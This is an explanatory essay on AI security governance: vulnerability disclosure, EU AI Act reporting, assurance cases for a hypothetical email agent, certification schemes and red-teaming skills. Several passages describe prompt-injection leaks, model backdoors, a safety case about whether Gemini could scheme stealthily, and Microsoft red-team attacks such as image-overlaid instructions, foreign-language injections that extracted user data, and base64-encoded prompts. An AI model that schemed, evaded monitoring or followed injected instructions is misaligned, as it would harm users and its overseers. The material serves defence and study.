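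This format suits behavioural failures better than a CVE record does, because the reporter doesn't have to name a faulty component. But if every wrong or offensive answer qualifies, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more reports than its staff can read. Evidence of how often each flaw occurs and how much harm it does would help staff decide which reports to investigate first.

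Users of a model also need somewhere to find the flaws its developer already knows about. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding a security section to model cards, the short documents that describe a model's training and uses. However, an earlier study that Appel cites found that fewer than half of the models examined had a card, and fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had the section on risks and limitations filled in.

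Outside testers take a legal risk when they look for flaws without the developer's permission. A 2022 US Justice Department policy directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, and the policy concerns security flaws, so testing for dangerous medical advice or racial bias may fall outside it. Attempts to provoke forbidden answers also often break a developer's terms of use, and the developer can close the tester's account for this.

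Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to take legal action against testers who follow published rules, and to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope. Developers reasonably worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Rules can reduce this risk by requiring testers to use their own accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw and delete any private data they obtain. Developers who already intend to leave honest testers alone give up little by promising this publicly.

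### One flaw in many vendors' models

In conventional software, the CVE Program generally gives a flaw in shared code one identifier, no matter how many products include that code. Separately trained models have no shared code to list in a CVE record, but the same attack may work on several of them, as deceptive pop-ups aimed at web agents did. If a tester reports such an attack to only one developer, the other developers' models remain exposed.

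Longpre and colleagues propose a central body that would pass reports to every affected developer, much as the CERT Coordination Center does for conventional software. Its hardest decision would be when to publish the details. People who find software flaws commonly keep the details private for a fixed period, such as 45 or 90 days, while the vendor prepares a patch. A jailbreak may still have no complete fix when that period ends, and anyone who has the text that demonstrates it can use it to attack the model. The body could publish the type of attack, the affected versions and the available safeguards, and give the exact text only to developers and trusted testers. Companies that run downloaded models would be hard to reach, because nobody has a full list of them.

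### Incidents that companies must report in the European Union

The EU AI Act makes some reports compulsory. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
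- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

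The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

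The email agent's leak of a supplier's contract would probably not count as a serious incident, and answering customers' mail is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the reply also contained personal data, EU law would generally require the company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The contract may also give the supplier a right to be told about the leak.

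The Act's duty also starts only after serious harm, so it would not cover most near misses. Under American vehicle law, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo's safety board decided on the first construction-zone recall on 8 June, and NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June.

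## Assurance cases and certification

After the leak, the company narrows the email agent's access, retests it and improves the monitoring. It now has a lot of evidence in separate files, and a manager has to decide whether it is good enough to put the agent back into service. An assurance case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), safety engineers introduced such arguments in the 1970s and began to structure them formally in the 1990s.

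An assurance case is made of these parts:

- A claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false.
- Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test result or a code review.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim.
- A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the agent sent a contract. An undercutting defeater only weakens a reason for believing the claim. For example, if the company discovers that its testers used last year's model, the agent may still be safe, but the test no longer helps to show that it is.

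### Assurance 2.0

In many assurance cases, the smaller claims make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it. Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method, steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose a company argues that its agent can't leak contracts because one program checks its emails and another checks its web requests. The conclusion follows only if the agent has no other way to send data. The company has to state this condition as a "side-claim" and support it, which may lead someone to notice that the agent can also send data from a command line.

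Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, build arguments from five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim exact, for example by replacing "the agent keeps secrets" with a limit on leaks per million tasks.
- Decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones, such as one for each route by which data can leave.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the live agent with a test copy.
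- Calculation works out one figure from others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence that directly supports it.

An assurance case is complete when every defeater has been refuted or openly accepted as a residual risk. Refuting a defeater may require changing the system. Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard for the result, which is that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

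Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is close to 1 if the evidence is much more likely when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and negative if it counts against the claim.

Suppose the company claims that the agent leaks a confidential document in at most one task in a million, and its evidence is a test of 3,000 ordinary emails without a leak. An agent that leaks once in a million tasks would pass this test 99.7 per cent of the time, and one that leaks once in a thousand would pass 5 per cent of the time. The measure is 0.90, so the test is good evidence against the higher leak rate. But an agent that leaks once in 100,000 tasks also breaks the claim, and it would pass 97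 per cent of the time, so the measure is only 0.01 against that rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as low, medium and high to exact numbers. In their example, engineers checked a program that judges test results, but only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old check provides no evidence about the new ones, and the measure falls to zero. The company is in a similar position each time its supplier replaces the agent's model.

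### A case for the email agent

The company's main claim is that the agent sends all or part of a confidential document outside the company without an employee's approval in at most one task in a million. Each incoming email is one task, so at a thousand emails a day the limit allows about one leak every 2.7 years.

The threat model includes strangers and customers who know how the agent works and can send it up to 100 emails a day. It also includes hostile text in any document the agent reads, and a backdoor in the model. It leaves out attackers who have an administrator's password and employees who misuse their right to approve replies, so the company needs a separate assurance case for them.

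The agent starts each email with an empty context. Before a reply goes out, an ordinary program checks which documents the agent opened while preparing it. If any has a "confidential" label, the program holds the reply until an employee approves it. The company splits its main claim into four. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Part | Claim | Main evidence | Most serious defeater |
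| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | No reply leaves without approval if the agent opened a document labelled confidential | A proof about the release program, and a checked list of every route out of the agent's computer | A confidential document has no label |
| Test | Fewer than one ordinary email in 50 leads to an approval request, so employees have time to read each one | 42 requests from 3,000 randomly chosen emails | An attacker triggers hundreds of requests, and tired employees approve them |
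| Monitoring | The company detects any leak within a day | Fake leaks that staff send out to see whether the monitor notices | The monitor relies on the same labels |
| Repair | The company can cut off the agent's access within an hour, and no changed version enters service untested | Timed drills and change records | The supplier replaces the model without notice |

Only containment could support a figure as low as one in a million. The release program holds a reply regardless of how the model behaves, so the threat model can include a backdoor. The test has a more limited purpose, and 3,000 emails are enough for it.

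The monitoring claim resembles one in a published safety case about AI-assisted hacking, that "incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that this claim had a defeater and that the safety case did not explain how it would be addressed. Under Assurance 2.0, the defeater would have to be refuted, reduced or accepted as a residual risk. If the doubt is significant and can't be removed, the case fails.

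### The weakest link

The weakest assumption in the email agent's assurance case is that somebody has labelled every confidential document. Confidentiality is a matter of judgement, so no program can prove that the labels are right. Attackers will also deliberately look for a confidential document without a label, and will keep asking until they find one. Monitoring gives little protection, because a monitor that uses the same labels will miss the same documents.

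Suppose the company has 18,000 unlabelled documents, audits 300 of them at random and finds nothing confidential. By the rule of three, up to 1 per cent of the unlabelled documents, or 180, could still be confidential. An attacker who finds one of these could send 100 emails in a day and extract it with each one. Those 100 leaks would be as many as the company's claim allows in 100 million tasks, or about 274 years of mail. Monitoring and repair might stop the attacker after the first day, but by then the company would have broken its claim.

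The company can deal with this defeater by having the release program treat every document as confidential unless it is on an approved list. If the agent needs only 200 price lists and product guides for most of its work, two employees can read all of them. More replies will wait for approval. Both employees could still misjudge the same document, which the manager can record as a residual risk.

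The wording of the main claim leaves another gap. If an employee approves every request without reading it, contracts could leak without violating the claim, because each release was approved. The company should require the employee to check the documents and the recipient, and send some false requests to measure how often employees notice a problem.

Even a good argument may contain a mistake that nobody has found, and this possibility can matter more than the claimed rate. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident its assessors are, and they interpret 95 per cent confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. Suppose the agent leaks once in a million tasks if the argument is right and once in a thousand if it is wrong. The expected rate is then

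0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

This is about 50 leaks per million tasks. To bring the expected rate down to about two per million, the company would need 99.9 per cent confidence in its argument. That much confidence would be hard to justify in a case that depends on people's judgement of documents, so the manager should treat one in a million as a design target, not a prediction.

### Does an assurance case invite confirmation bias?

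People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe after about 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

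Bloomfield and Rushby regard confirmation bias as one of the main dangers in assurance. They recommend making the search for defeaters part of the case, asking whether each piece of evidence would also fit the opposite claim, and writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers also help, but they often join late in the process.

Insincere or careless authors can still misuse these methods. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias. Authors can also make a case look well tested by filling it with objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each one was included or dismissed, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

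A review of a real assurance case gives some idea of how much outsiders can find. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the best humans to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have enough of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people examined this argument part-time for three months.

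The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or described the system and its human oversight in enough detail. They also challenged the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. DeepMind could answer that a deliberate saboteur would have to disguise a harmful update as an honest mistake. That takes some stealth, but it is hard to see why it would take as much as the best humans have.

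The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. The same distinction applies to the email agent.

The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps using little more than a published document. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 itself, since Bloomfield helped create the method and no comparison group used a different one. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise useful but not its results. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which may introduce the opposite bias to a developer's. This approach is reasonable if somebody else hears both sides and has the authority to stop the release. The charge of confirmation bias is therefore fair when the developer writes, reviews and accepts its own case,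 but much weaker when a hostile reader can block the case.

### What a certificate attests

In certification, an authorised body formally states that something meets a standard. Buyers can misunderstand a certificate if they don't check what it covers:

- A product certificate covers a particular version of a product in a described setting. For the email agent, it might confirm that the release program holds unapproved documents.
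- A process certificate covers how people do a piece of work, such as collecting training data or testing a new model.
- An organisation's certificate covers its management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and records.
- A person's certificate shows that the holder has met a standard of knowledge or skill.

Only the product certificate directly concerns what the agent does. Process and organisation certificates overlap in practice, because auditors judge an organisation partly by its processes.

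The Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying secure products, require a fixed product, a written security target and an evaluation that another laboratory can repeat. A learned system can only partly meet each requirement.

A company can keep an agent's model the same by downloading it and leaving its parameters unchanged. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and documents, so the evaluated version has to include all of these. If the company rents a hosted model, it may not be able to keep the same version.

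The security target can specify exactly what the agent may open and send. No one can define good advice or a suitable tone as exactly, so a product certificate would have to leave these qualities out or rely on people's ratings.

Results will also vary when the evaluation is repeated. If an agent fails 2 per cent of independent trials, a laboratory that runs 200 trials will see between one and eight failures about 96 per cent of the time. If the standard allows no more than four failures, the agent will pass about 63 per cent of the time. A fair standard therefore has to specify enough trials to keep the uncertainty small. Even then, results against skilled attackers will depend on who the attackers are.

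A certificate can also become outdated when the product hasn't changed. Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, warns that no finite set of guardrails resists every hostile prompt, so he expects companies to keep updating their defences (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). This makes a fixed certificate less useful, because the agent needs updates to stay secure and each update changes the certified product.

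The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards arise in a component's surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing where it will operate. A certificate for a general-purpose language model would have the same limitation, because the model's maker doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or send contracts.

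### Current schemes

The schemes in this table differ in legal force. UL 4600 and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary standards, for example, while the AI Act is law.

| Scheme and status | What it covers | Evidence | When the model changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 for self-driving vehicles; third edition published March 2023 | Product: the vehicle and the systems that support it | A safety case and an independent assessment, with no set pass mark for driving | The maker analyses the effects and updates the safety case |
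| ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles; published December 2024 | Product and process: the vehicle's AI components and their development | Safety requirements, data records, tests and an assurance argument | The maker reviews the argument, using experience from the road |
| EASA's rules for AI in aviation; proposed November 2025 | Product: an AI component in its aviation setting | Records of data, training, testing and human oversight | The maker handles it as a design change, and major changes need approval |
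| ARP6983/ED-324 from SAE and EUROCAE; still a draft in late 2025 | Process: developing aviation products that use machine learning | Records that link requirements, data, model and tests | The developer repeats the affected steps; the model doesn't learn in service |
| The US FDA's predetermined change control plans; final AI guidance published December 2024 | Product: a medical device and a list of planned changes | Device tests, plus a plan for making and checking each change | Changes within the plan need no new submission |
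| Article 15 of the EU AI Act; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Product: a high-risk AI system | Documents and tests on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A substantial change needs a new assessment, with an exception for some planned changes |
| ISO/IEC 42001; published December 2023 | Organisation: its system for managing AI | An audit of policies, risk assessments and records | The certificate continues, and auditors later check how the organisation handled changes |
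| ETSI EN 304 223; national adoption began by January 2026 | Product and process: the security of AI systems from design to retirement | Threat models, security tests and records | A major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests |

EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency, and SAE and EUROCAE are standards bodies for the industry. The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly because EU aviation law has its own approval system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

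ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets a baseline for deployed AI systems. The Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), excludes systems that academics build only for research and won't deploy. This baseline is the easiest of the listed schemes to apply to the email agent, because it isn't limited to vehicles, aircraft or high-risk uses under EU law.

### Europe's missing standards

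Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume it meets the corresponding part of the law.

These standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

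The first standard, EN 18286, gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains, so it applies to a provider's processes. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development when the European Parliament updated its briefing.

One of those is a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. The standards bodies sent out the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the comment period. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard will cover poisoned training data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and will include "objective criteria" for decisions about technical measures. For now, a provider can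 use a harmonised standard to support its claims about management but not its claims about security.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting CVs but not answering customers' mail, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If the company told the same agent to rank job applications arriving in its mailbox, the agent could become high-risk without any change to its parameters.

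The Act also has a transition rule that could discourage repairs. A high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A provider whose old model has a known weakness might therefore put off retraining it to avoid the cost of a new assessment.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical way to deal with updates. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device must seek a new authorisation. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission if it follows the agreed procedure.

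Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a doctor looks at them sooner. The figures in this example are invented. The FDA's guidance asks for a plan with three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on images from more hospitals and make it work with a new type of X-ray machine. It can't use the plan to start diagnosing cancer, because that would change the device's intended use.
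2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment considers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Retraining for the new machine might make the program worse on images from the old one, for example, so the protocol requires tests on both.

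The protocol might require the program to find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on each type of machine, with the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval above that mark. If it finds a share p of n cases, the lower end is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On the old machine, the retrained program finds 376 of 400 cases, or 94 per cent. The lower end of the confidence interval is 91.7 per cent, so the program passes. On the new machine it finds 47 of 50, also 94 per cent, but the lower end is only 87.4 per cent, so the manufacturer can't release the update for that machine yet. If the program keeps finding 94 per cent, about 136 cases in total would be enough for it to pass.

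The pass mark should be a fixed minimum, not a comparison with the last version. If each update could score one percentage point lower than the one before, ten updates could lower the program's score from 94 to 84 per cent without breaking the rule. The manufacturer also needs to keep the test images away from the people who train the model.

An approved plan doesn't guarantee that every later version is safe. The FDA judges the procedure beforehand and usually doesn't review each new version before release, so patients' safety depends on the manufacturer following the procedure honestly. The plan also can't cover a change that nobody expected. If hospitals start using the program on children and its accuracy falls, the manufacturer may need a fix that the FDA hasn't approved.

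The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. Under both schemes, it is difficult to describe future changes narrowly enough for an assessor to judge them.

The company could write such a plan for its email agent. The plan might allow a new version of the model if it passes a test on 3,000 fresh emails, resists all the attacks that worked on earlier versions and leaves the release program unchanged. Giving the agent a new tool would require a new assurance case. The plan would work only if the company could keep the old model until the new one passed, so the company would need a contract that lets it refuse or delay the supplier's updates.

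The comparison with X-rays is limited because an email can have many acceptable replies and attackers keep changing what they send. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung, and so whether the program was right. A change plan can therefore protect the agent's rules about documents and recipients quite well, but it gives a weaker guarantee about the quality of the agent's advice.

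### Are process certificates more than paperwork?

Supporters of process certificates argue that good working practices protect every version of a product, while a test covers only one. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European consumer organisation ANEC helped develop EN 18286, which translates the law into practical processes that people can verify. BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) adds that the standard can improve records and oversight, make assessments more efficient and reduce a company's exposure to liability. BSI has an interest in recommending the standard because it sells it, but the benefits are plausible. For example, a company can't connect a test result to the agent in use unless it records which model it is running.

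Aviation provides stronger evidence that a disciplined process can produce very reliable software. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to check that the software met its safety requirements. The industry checks this mostly through reviews, code analysis and tests, which are slow and expensive.

A process that checks a product against its requirements can't make up for requirements that are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in the requirements or in earlier work such as hazard analysis. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the makers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Learned systems are especially exposed to this problem because so much of what people want from them is not written in any requirement.

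Critics can also point to the Nimrod, which had a safety case but was still dangerous. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similarly weak evidence about the email agent, because it covers how the company manages AI and not this agent's replies. The certificate could have been valid before the leak and remained valid afterward.

Outsiders may have trouble judging whether the standards require enough. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request that the Commission make the development of these standards more open. Open drafts would let independent testers check whether a standard requires evidence of how a system behaves or only documents about procedures.

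Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tests of a model can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the process and the organisation. But they warn against treating a safety case as a "compliance deliverable", which people produce to satisfy a rule and don't use to understand the risks. Both sides could accept this position, and it is the better view of process certificates. A certificate supports a claim about behaviour only when the process includes demanding tests of the product and the results can stop a release.

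An auditor can check this in the company's records. For the email agent, the auditor could choose three recent model updates and ask for the test results, the unresolved defeaters and the name of the person who approved each release. A record of an update that failed and stayed out of service, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did, would be good evidence that the process can block an update. If no update has ever failed, the auditor should examine the tests, because the updates may all have been good or the pass marks may have been too low.

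## Skills, tools and roles

A record of a failed update is good evidence only if the people who ran the test knew how to make the test demanding. Most companies will look for these people among their security staff, who already have some of the necessary skills.

### What security staff already know

Adversarial thinking carries over almost unchanged. A tester who asks how someone could misuse a web form can ask the same about an agent that sends email. Access control becomes even more useful, because withholding a permission from the agent limits the damage it can do, however badly its model behaves. Incident responders still contain the damage, save the records, find the cause and tell the people affected, in that order.

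NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much of AI security is already familiar. It updates an American catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity jobs. Its AI security list has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 38 of these 90 for the update and reused the other 52 (58 per cent). This count weights all statements equally, although learning statistics takes much longer than learning the name of a new attack.

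### What they have to learn

One crash is enough to demonstrate the Apache flaw, but a tester of the email agent has to estimate how often an attack succeeds. Suppose the team wants to know whether a warning in the agent's instructions makes it less likely to obey a particular malicious email. The agent leaks a contract in 9 of 20 runs without the warning and 5 of 20 with it. A gap this large would often arise by chance even if the warning did nothing. The same proportions in 200 runs of each version would be convincing evidence that the warning helps, at least against that email.

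The two versions being compared should differ only in the warning, and whoever judges the replies shouldn't know which version produced them. The team should fix the number of runs and the definition of a leak in advance. Otherwise it can keep testing until the figures look good.

Knowledge of a model's training, data and abilities helps a tester decide where to look. If the supplier trained the model mostly on English text, the tester should try other languages. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large model may follow malicious instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, while a small model may not understand them. Testing the small model with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

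Security staff also have to write claims that a test could prove wrong. "The agent handles refunds safely" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, on emails like last quarter's, fewer than one reply in 1,000 promises a refund larger than the amount in the order system. From this claim, a tester can work out which emails to sample, what to count and roughly how many replies to check.

### Findings that stay open

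Security teams are used to reproducing a flaw, fixing it and closing the ticket. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why this is harder when a prompt produces a harmful reply. Testers may not know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked or which similar prompts would also work, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

Practitioners therefore cannot expect to reproduce every finding on demand and close it for good. If a malicious email fails in all 20 test runs after a repair, it could still succeed up to about 14 per cent of the time. The ticket should stay open, and the team should repeat the test whenever the model changes. The team can still close a finding for good if the company removes the permission the attack depends on.

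### Older tools and newer ones

Familiar security tools now have open-source counterparts for learned systems. For example, garak is a scanner from NVIDIA, and PyRIT is a testing framework that Microsoft's red team built for its own work.

| Older tool | Its job | Newer example | What the newer tool still can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner | Checks a system for known flaws | garak sends a model many known kinds of attack | Show how the model would resist an attacker who adapts |
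| Fuzzer | Feeds a program generated inputs until it crashes | PyRIT rewords or encodes a starting prompt in many ways | Recognise every bad reply, since nothing crashes |
| Penetration-testing kit | Runs and combines exploits | PyRIT carries out attacks over several messages and scores the answers | Decide which harms matter to the company |
| Log platform | Collects and searches records of events | OpenTelemetry records model and tool calls in a common format, for a log platform to store | Establish whether a reply was correct |
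| Software inventory | Lists components and their versions | CycloneDX can list models and datasets as well as code | Reveal what a model learned or whether it has a backdoor |

The difficulty of scoring replies limits most automated testing. PyRIT can use a language model to grade replies, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where they have relied on human experts. In an inventory, the entry for a rented model can be only as complete as the supplier's account of how it trained the model.

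### What practitioners know and do

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals online and observed 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They published the work in February 2026 but recruited the professionals through a university alumni network and at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be out of date.

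Five of the 12 professionals had come across a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with new threats, mainly through social media, blogs and other online material. None mentioned capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, although these are a popular way to learn ordinary security.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. This finding is weak. They made six comparisons among 12 people, and only the link with privacy education remains statistically significant if the usual 5 per cent threshold is divided by six to allow for the number of comparisons. More seriously, the survey question behind the comparisons asked whether people agreed that "machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem", which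 someone could strongly believe without worrying about attacks.

Fifteen students tried two capture-the-flag exercises, with 15 minutes for each. In the first, they taught a bakery's program to sort sentences into product categories, and 12 succeeded. In the second, they tried to poison a chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one cookie for another product. Nobody succeeded, although ten specialised in information security. About half the students thought the time was too short. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security, but the results show increased interest rather than an ability to carry out or prevent an attack.

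Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each one, the Microsoft-based team spoke to a developer of machine-learning models and to someone responsible for security; in some organisations, these were the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their learned systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with malware and targeted phishing.

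Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted these attacks because they expected large companies to have tested the libraries, an expectation they brought from ordinary software. But a library without memory errors can still train a model that an altered picture will fool.

The market for AI security services has grown. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the British government's technology department, covered 50 firms that sell AI security and 200 that sell software security between November 2025 and January 2026. Earlier government studies had counted 66 AI security providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026. Penetration testing was still the main service for both AI and software, but AI services were less standardised, and services for retiring AI systems were often limited or experimental.

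Of these firms, 92 per cent knew about the government's AI security code. However, they sell security, while Kumar and colleagues interviewed organisations that needed it, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to measure how much practice has improved. Buyers may have changed less, since about half of the providers said that clients with little interest in these services thought their existing security was enough or underestimated the risk.

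Surveys of individual workers also suggest that skills are still scarce. The publisher O'Reilly surveyed more than 1,300 technology professionals, and 33.9 per cent saw a shortage of AI security skills (Library Learning Space, 2024). In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity, 41 per cent of respondents called AI a critical skill, according to OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026). The questions differ too much to show a trend, and the ISC2 respondents may have meant using AI for security work rather than testing the security of AI.

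### Microsoft's red team

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products that use generative AI. The team starts with a harm that could happen where a product is actually used, then works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it.

Simple methods often worked as well as attacks that use a model's parameters to calculate changes to its input. One model that accepts pictures usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team placed the instructions over an image. In another operation, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, then used another injection to make the product write a script that ran them. Running the script extracted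 private user data. A tester who examined only the model would probably have missed this attack.

Ordinary software flaws mattered too. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the server send requests to internal systems the attacker couldn't reach directly. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. An accurate software inventory could have revealed the old version before the red team arrived.

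One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies concerns an ordinary software flaw, but they chose the cases as illustrations and don't count how often such flaws mattered. They recommend that red teams look both for such flaws and for weaknesses in the model. AI can now find many flaws in code, so red teams can spend more time on how a product's parts work together.

The team also plays users who mean no harm. With guidance from specialists in psychology and medicine, it has played a person in distress in long conversations with chatbots. To look for gender bias in an image generator, it sent prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each and labelled the results by hand. Fifty images can reveal a strong bias, but the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way, so a small bias could go unnoticed.

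The team is describing its own work and doesn't estimate how many weaknesses it missed, so this account is better evidence about which attacks work than about how thoroughly a red team can examine a product.

### What the new certificates test

Several organisations now offer individual certificates in AI security. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* announces one for people who already hold the CISM or CISSP security qualification. The exam has 90 questions, with 31 per cent on governance, 31 per cent on risk and 38 per cent on technologies and controls. ISACA lists 22 supporting tasks, including designing tests and monitoring security metrics, but none mentions statistics or experiment design.

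CompTIA, another certification body, launched its exam on 17 February 2026. Candidates have 60 minutes to answer up to 60 questions, some of them practical, and securing AI systems makes up the largest part of the exam, at 40 per cent (CompTIA, *SecAI+*). CompTIA (2025) lists prompt injection, access control, monitoring and many other topics in its exam objectives, but not how to choose a sample size. CompTIA says its lists aren't exhaustive, so a question on sample size could still appear.

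The training company OffSec has a much more practical exam. According to OffSec's *AI-300*, candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company that uses AI and document the weaknesses they find. This is closer to a red teamer's job than answering multiple-choice questions, but candidates can find a way in without estimating how often an attack works or showing that a repair makes it succeed less often.

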